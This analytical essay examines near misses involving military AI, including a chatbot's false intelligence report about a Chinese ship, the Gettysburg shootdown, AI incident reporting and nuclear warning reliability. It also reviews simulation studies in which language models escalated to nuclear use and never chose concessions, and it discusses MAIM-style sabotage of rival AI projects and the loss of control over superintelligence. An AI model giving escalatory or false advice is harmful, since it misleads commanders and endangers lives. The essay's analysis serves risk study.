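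U.S. Navy investigators call the second jet's escape a "near miss", but none of the ship's own barriers saved it. The pilot's acceleration may have done so, or the missile may have run out of energy. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics scheme for aircraft would count it either as an escape by chance or as a collision that a pilot's action prevented. The shootdown a minute earlier leaves little doubt that the second jet came close to being hit. Very few near misses can be compared with an almost identical case in which the harm occurred.

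| | Chinese ship, 2026 | USS Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | No boarding | One jet lost, one narrowly missed |
| Technology | Chatbot | Automated combat system |
| Main evidence | Four unnamed sources | Navy investigation |
| Why the harm stopped short | Officials re-examined the report, for unknown reasons | Second jet accelerated; missile's motor burned out |
| Repairs made public | None | Software fixes and retraining |

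The difference in evidence had practical consequences. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a 152-page investigation that found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy also discovered that the IFF fault affected many other ships. According to TWZ, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis problems since the incident and has begun 15 training initiatives. In the case of the Chinese ship, nobody outside the government can say whether other analysts still use the same chatbot in the same way.

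The investigation also has limits, partly because the Navy was investigating itself. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the Navy released the findings on 4 December 2025, almost a year after the shootdown, together with findings on three other incidents. The investigators found that the captain's decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent" and that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. The Navy removed the names of those responsible and any punishments, so readers cannot tell whether it held anyone above the captain to account.

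The near miss of the second jet is probably on record mainly because the first jet was lost. Military safety statistics are also built around harm. In October 2026 the Navy reported its highest number of Class A mishaps involving aircraft and vessels in ten years, according to *US Navy reports highest number of Class A aviation, afloat mishaps* (Ceder, 2026). Class A is the most serious category. Such a tally leaves out a missile that misses a jet and lands in the sea, or a boarding that officials cancel, because neither causes the kind of loss it counts.

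### What counts as an AI incident

The civilian schemes for recording AI failures come closer to covering near misses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The case of the Chinese ship counts as a hazard because the chatbot's error harmed nobody, and the chatbot's first wrong answer was already a hazard before anyone acted on it. The label does not distinguish an error on one analyst's screen from an error that has put aircraft in the air, just as the American categories for nuclear accidents do not count the barriers that remained.

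Gettysburg would be an incident if Aegis counts as AI, which is debatable. The American strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war is harder to classify. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating reports continuing questions about the role of Maven, the Pentagon's AI command-and-control system, and says that outdated data was the likely cause. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign who blame people. Both accounts could be true, because someone has to keep a targeting system's data up to date. But a database limited to failures caused by AI might include the strike on Keating's account and exclude it on Albergotti's. The strike did lead to a visible repair. Keating reports that the company Palantir afterwards changed Maven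 so that it re-reviews its underlying intelligence before making recommendations.

The AI Incident Database, a public civilian collection, accepts alleged near harm as well as harm, so it could include the Chinese ship. But it depends heavily on the press. One entry is The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026), which concerns the use of an American company's AI in strikes on Iran and does not appear to describe a malfunction. A military near miss can enter such a collection only if somebody talks to a journalist. The number of entries will therefore partly reflect how willing officials are to leak, and they may be more willing when AI is already in the news.

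Legal duties to report are narrower. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems to the extent they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Even for civilian systems, its duty to report "serious incidents" covers events that lead to harm, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The duty does not cover the ship's case, both because the use was military and because nobody was hurt.

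It is less clear whether the Pentagon requires its staff to report AI errors that did no harm. Officials told Lillis and Cohen that different parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards, and that there is no single standard for verifying the tools' output. Verification is not the same as reporting, though. CNN's account mentions no reporting rule, but a particular command could still have one.

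A duty to report such errors would be worthwhile because personnel use these systems so often. TechRadar cites a Pentagon statement that more than 1.3 million personnel had used the department's chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, and had entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. If one prompt in a million led to a false claim in an official report, there would be tens of false claims. Reporting every wrong chatbot answer would be impractical, so a workable rule might cover errors in reports sent outside the analyst's office and require urgent notification if forces had moved. The Pentagon could then estimate how often such errors occur and where people catch them.

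### Reviews, agreements and a channel to Beijing

One proposal would extend fail-safe reviews from nuclear weapons to AI used in intelligence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, promotes these reviews, in which a nuclear state examines its own forces and command systems for ways that an accident, a false warning, a cyberattack or an unauthorised act could lead to nuclear use. A state can do this without trusting a rival or revealing secrets to it. For AI, reviewers could plant false reports in exercises and record who catches them and when. The results would show whether the catch in spring 2026 was routine or lucky, which CNN's account leaves open. But the armed forces would be judging themselves, as in the Gettysburg investigation, and outsiders could not check the repairs if the review were secret.

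Other proposals need two states to cooperate. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea, which set rules for warships and aircraft that came close to each other. The defence scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have suggested a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Such an agreement would help if, for example, an uncrewed boat rammed a foreign warship and neither side knew whether anyone had ordered it. It would have helped less in the case of the Chinese ship, because people would have carried out the boarding deliberately, based on a mistaken belief.

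On 25 September 2026, a week after CNN's story, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, following a summit between President Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping. It also announced regular talks, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The two sides planned another exchange by November. These are early arrangements, and the announcement does not show that officials on both sides could use the channel at any hour.

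Chinese commentators had called for something similar. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, presents the ship incident as a reason for the two countries to work together on AI safety. Shen Yi of Fudan University told the newspaper that AI's military advantages become risks when speed takes precedence over verification. The Global Times had an obvious interest in publicizing an American blunder, but CNN's sources made much the same complaint.

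A channel to Beijing would probably have been most useful after a boarding, when Washington could have explained the mistake before Chinese commanders decided for themselves what it meant. Asking Beijing beforehand what was on the ship might have exposed the error, but if the intelligence had been right, the question would have warned the people moving the cargo. Governments also have little reason to admit a near miss that the other side has not noticed. Washington and Moscow had a hotline in 1979, but Brezhnev may still have learned of NORAD's false alarm that year from the newspapers.

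## Whether nuclear experience carries over to military AI and AI rivalry

The idea of a crisis channel between Washington and Beijing comes from the Cold War, as does the hope that careful people will catch a machine's mistakes in time. People who infer stability from survival already assume that whatever prevented nuclear use will last. To extend that inference to AI-enabled forces, they must also assume that whatever prevented nuclear use will work in a different kind of system. In the nuclear cases, officers usually had a few minutes to check a warning, and some of their checks could fail independently of one another. They knew roughly how their equipment went wrong, the equipment changed slowly, and only a few states were involved. AI changes all five conditions, in some respects for the better.

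### Time to decide

Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders facing a possible nuclear attack may have weeks to decide or only minutes. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025) reviews the debate over how AI would affect that time. Optimists expect AI to recover some of the time lost to hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles by sorting satellite and radar data faster than people can. Pessimists fear that machines will act before anyone can step in. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes, though prices later recovered.

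Both could be right about the same system. If software cuts the assessment of a warning from five minutes to one, a president gains four minutes to think, unless the armed forces use the saved time to launch sooner. Extra time also helps less outside missile warning, because waiting does not reveal that a name on a target list is wrong.

### Better sensors and shared faults

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways AI could strengthen warning systems. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of earlier ones, or look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor.

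Such tools might have helped with some of the known false alarms. In October 1979, the object's speed and altitude could have shown that the radar at Mount Hebo was tracking a rocket body in orbit. A program that looks for odd patterns could have flagged the missile counts of June 1980. The Norwegian rocket of 1995 would have been harder to identify, because its flight resembled a Trident missile's.

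An example with invented numbers shows what a better sensor is worth. Suppose that an attack has a chance of 1 in 100,000 on a given day. A sensor detects 99.9 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. In a million days there would be about 10 real attacks and 100 false alarms, so most alarms would be false. By Bayes' rule:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.00001 × 0.999) / (0.00001 × 0.999 + 0.99999 × 0.0001) ≈ 9%

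If a second sensor of the same quality agrees, and its faults are independent of the first one's, the probability of an attack rises from 9 per cent to 99.9 per cent. If the second sensor has exactly the same faults, the probability stays at 9 per cent. Most real pairs of sensors fall between these two cases.

| How often the second sensor repeats the first one's false alarms | Chance that a double alarm means an attack | Average time between false double alarms |
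|---|---|---|
| Only by coincidence | 99.9% | 270,000 years |
| 1 time in 100 | 91% | 2,700 years |
| 1 time in 10 | 50% | 270 years |
| Always | 9% | 27 years |

If the two sensors share even a tenth of their faults, most of the benefit of the second is lost. Cutting a single sensor's false alarms tenfold would raise the probability that an alarm means an attack only from 9 to 50 per cent, so adding an independent second sensor helps much more than improving the first. The probability also depends on the political situation. In a crisis where the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 1,000, a single alarm from the original sensor means an attack 91 per cent of the time. Agahi warns that AI may lack this kind of context.

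AI could therefore weaken the barriers while improving every sensor. Two warning centres that run the same model, or models trained on the same data, probably share more faults than a satellite and a radar do. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts miss. That could help detect real attacks earlier. But if officers see only the combined answer, they can no longer do what NORAD's officers did and check a warning against the separate sensors.

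When several decision-makers rely on the same source, they can also be no more reliable than one. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, models an alliance whose members vote on whether to retaliate. In simulations with four members, equal votes and a majority threshold usually gave the best balance between credible retaliation and accidental retaliation, and letting one member decide gave the worst. Suppose each member votes to retaliate 90 per cent of the time after a real attack and 10 per cent of the time after a false alarm. If three votes are needed, the alliance retaliates after about 95 per cent of real attacks and 0.4 per cent of false alarms. If all four members rely on one AI assessment and vote alike, the figures become 90 and 10 per cent, the same as for a single member. Aambø concedes that real allies share intelligence and influence one another,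 so their votes would hardly be independent even without AI.

### Knowing how the system fails

Some officers who rejected false alarms, including Petrov and NORAD's staff in June 1980, had a good idea of what a fault looked like. Shanahan doubts that people will understand AI equally well. Errors could spread between connected systems, and several models working together could behave in ways that nobody programmed.

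Shanahan worries most about systems outside the formal chain of nuclear command, such as intelligence tools, conventional sensors and chatbots that help with planning. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many others feed into them. Leaders might not know that AI had shaped what they were reading, so he wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He wrote this several months before the Chinese ship incident, in which commanders apparently received no such notice.

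Testing can't fully replace experience, because nobody has data from a nuclear war to train or check a model. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the Soviet project RYaN as a warning because, they say, programmers fed it selective data. If Miles is right that RYaN was still unfinished in 1983, it is a weak example, but their point about missing data doesn't depend on it.

What operators learn about an AI system may also go out of date quickly. An armed force that replaces its model every few months might never leave the early period in which, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, false alarms are more common. Near misses with one version would be weaker evidence about the next. Frequent updates also have an advantage, since developers can correct software much faster than engineers can replace a satellite. But an update improves safety only if the new version has fewer serious faults, and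 operators need time to find out whether it does.

Finally, more actors have more chances to misread one another. The number of pairs rises from one with two nuclear powers to 36 with nine. Many more states and companies can build or buy military AI, and a mistake by a state without nuclear weapons could still draw in an ally that has them. Having more actors would also give people more near misses to learn from if armed forces reported them, as airlines do, but most armed forces have little reason to.

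AI could also make a crisis less stable even if it made no mistakes. Shanahan considers it especially dangerous for many states to use AI to track missile submarines and mobile launchers, the weapons most likely to survive a first strike. Forty years of survival while submarines were hidden would then be poor evidence of continued survival once rivals can find them.

### What the promise of human control covers

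In Lima in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. As Shanahan describes it, AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a launch. The agreement is not legally binding. It covers the final decision but not the sensors, intelligence reports and planning tools that inform it, so a president could comply and still order a launch because two AI systems with the same fault gave the same wrong result.

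France, Britain and the United States used broader wording in a 2022 working paper for the United Nations, promising human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" could cover warning and intelligence, though the paper does not mention AI. The State Department put similar language into a draft declaration on military AI, but the final version leaves out any reference to nuclear weapons.

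*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that all nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that people will remain in control. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, but he considered its use in neighbouring systems almost certain. In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators that his command would use AI to speed up decisions while keeping it subordinate to people. His plan is consistent with the Biden–Xi statement, but it leaves open how much officers will check software that is fast and usually right.

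### Threats that a machine would carry out

A government might have a reason to break such a promise. By Schelling's logic of brinkmanship, a nuclear threat is more believable if the leader who made it can no longer call it off, and a machine that launches automatically would be the extreme case.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. They then read a more explicit warning that Russia would launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO used either. In one variant Putin kept control of the launch, while in another an AI system would launch as soon as Russian sensors detected NATO's missiles or aircraft.

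| Effect of automating the threat | 800 adults, September 2023 | About 1,060 adults, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seems more likely if NATO defies Russia | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Less support for defying Russia | Yes | Not statistically significant | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Accidental nuclear use seems more likely | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

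For the second experiment, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, which made the two variants more alike and the test harder. All three experiments found some evidence that automated threats are more effective, though on different measures. The members of Parliament were more willing to give way to an automated threat, but did not think it more likely to lead to nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought that backing down to a machine would be easier to explain to voters.

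Making the threat explicit mattered more than automating it. In the first experiment, 35 per cent of participants thought nuclear use was likely after the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat, automated or not. The scenario also made the automated threat unusually convincing, because participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would find it hard to prove this to an enemy, and bluffing would be much safer than switching the system on.

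The experiments are still worrying because they suggest that a state could gain by deliberately removing barriers. The system in the scenario has no assessor, commander or leader who could reject a false alarm. If it relied on the single sensor from the worked example, it would launch by mistake about once in 27 years of continuous service. Even the Soviet system Perimeter left the last step to officers in a bunker. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend building such systems, and the result for MPs suggests that the temptation to do so is limited.

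### Language models in simulated crises

A language model could influence a nuclear crisis without launch authority by advising the people who have it, so researchers have tested models in fictional crises. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Schneider, 2024), all five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

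*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a preprint from King's College London, is the best-known test since then. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two opposing imaginary nuclear superpowers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The two sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and told only the side that had made the move.

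| Share of each model's games with | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage, but for threats rather than use. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of violence only a quarter of the time.

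The rules of the game explain part of this. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, but both times it had chosen a lesser step, which a simulated accident then escalated. It used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A player who will lose everything on the final turn has little reason to hold back, unlike a real leader, who still has to govern a country the next day. Some scenarios also included a warning that an opportunity might not come again, which the models repeated when explaining their attacks. Payne describes the fictional states and victory conditions as deliberately artificial, and 21 games are too few to separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the scenario.

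He also did not have people play under the same rules. In wargames that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, military officers, officials and academics played a crisis in which some groups could hack the other side's nuclear command. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with that ability launched a nuclear attack. Both people and models use nuclear weapons in wargames far more readily than real leaders have since 1945, but because the rules were different, these figures do not show that people are more restrained than the models.

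Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, note that Payne's results led to alarming headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own game between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute and concluded that nobody yet knows where the escalation comes from. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, objects to using such games for policy unless someone first makes a case for their safety that others can audit. In many open-ended games, language models both choose the moves and decide what happens as a result, so a game can escalate because of how the model decides outcomes. Matlin would use the games only to find faults in models that might influence decisions.

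Jensen and colleagues ran a more controlled test, using 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, 76 of them about escalation. They gave the scenarios to eight models, with real states in the leading role. Each model answered every version of each question five times, with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. The models rarely chose actual use. Gemini did so most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the model most likely not to escalate at all.

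These rates look much lower than Payne's partly because he counted whole games. His games averaged about 16 turns, with two decisions a turn. If each decision independently had a 1.9 per cent chance of being nuclear use, 45 per cent of such games would include it at least once. The deadlines, the opponents and the different models may all help to explain the large gap that remains.

The answers were also unstable, with all five runs agreeing on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and three chose them more often when extra sentences described a threat to the state's survival. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. In *When AI Navigates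 the Fog of War* (2026), models asked to forecast the real war in Iran, rather than play a leader, rated a nuclear detonation as highly unlikely. An armed force could therefore get very different advice from the same model depending on how an officer phrases the question.

None of this escalation was a near miss, because it involved no weapons, orders or armed forces, and there was no harm to prevent. Like a laboratory test of a switch, a simulation can show that a possible barrier is weak, but not how often a real crisis would depend on it or whether the other barriers would hold. A simulation can cause a near miss if it enters a live warning system, as NORAD's test scenario did in November 1979. A model's advice to launch would also be a near miss if it reached commanders in a real crisis and somebody talked them out of following it.

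### Sabotage as deterrence between AI rivals

States may also try to deter one another over AI itself. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a way to do this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The paper predicts that any state that seems close to building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would frighten its rivals, because the state could either lose control of the AI and endanger everyone or keep control and dominate the rest. Rivals would therefore disable the project before it succeeded, and knowing this, no state would try to build one. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

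MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. In both cases, a state holds back because it cannot protect something valuable. But nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, so a government whose submarines will survive can wait and check a warning. Sabotage has to come before the rival's project succeeds, so a government that waits may lose its only chance to stop it. Nuclear deterrence is also more stable when each side's weapons are hard to destroy, while MAIM requires each side's AI projects to remain easy to damage.

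Detection is a serious problem because a dangerous training run may look much like an ordinary one from outside the data centre, whereas a satellite can see the heat from a missile launch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has a 5 per cent chance of starting a decisive project in a given year. Spies would notice such a project 80 per cent of the time, and would wrongly report one 10 per cent of the time when none existed. Only about 30 per cent of reports would then be right, so a government that acted on every report would mostly attack projects that were not decisive.

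It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI improves in many small steps, and two governments may disagree about which step is dangerous. A state could keep advancing because nobody had reacted to its earlier steps, much as India has gone further in each recent crisis with Pakistan.

The proposal also risks escalation. As *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes it, a state could use covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or physical strikes against a rival's AI project. If developers learned to protect their projects against hacking and sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. Security work that companies need to do anyway would then push rivals towards the most violent option.

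Hendrycks and his co-authors anticipated several of these problems. They recommend that states make clear in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project, and that they leave ordinary AI services alone. They also propose building large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and using inspections to make projects easier to judge. Inspections would help most with detection, but they require cooperation between governments that already suspect each other. Remote data centres would limit casualties but would not make a strike less likely to lead to war.

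Their more basic answer is that this kind of deterrence would arise whether or not anyone designed it, because a great power would act to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead. They compare it with an open American race to superintelligence, which they expect would typically end in extreme escalation. MAIM could be better than such a race and still be dangerous. Nuclear deterrence has also worked with vague thresholds, since no government has ever published exactly what would make it launch. But nuclear powers could at least agree on what a nuclear attack was.

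### What would count as a survived crisis

A crisis would test MAIM only if a government believed a rival's AI project was about to give the rival a decisive lead, the government prepared or carried out sabotage, and the rival considered hitting back. The crisis would count as survived if both then stopped short of war. Trade restrictions on computer chips do not meet this description, and neither does the Chinese ship incident, in which AI misled one side about something other than a rival's AI project. No such crisis is publicly known, so the record sets no upper limit on the chance that one would end in war.

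The closest precedent is Stuxnet, a computer program that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium plant at Natanz. The attack did not start a war at the time, which is mildly encouraging about covert sabotage, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The sabotage also did not settle the dispute. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* lists damage to Natanz among the events of the war in March 2026.

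A survived AI crisis might also go unrecorded, because even the government that was attacked might never learn of it. If a rival state sabotages a training run, the developers may blame the failure on a software bug, and the rival has every reason to keep quiet.
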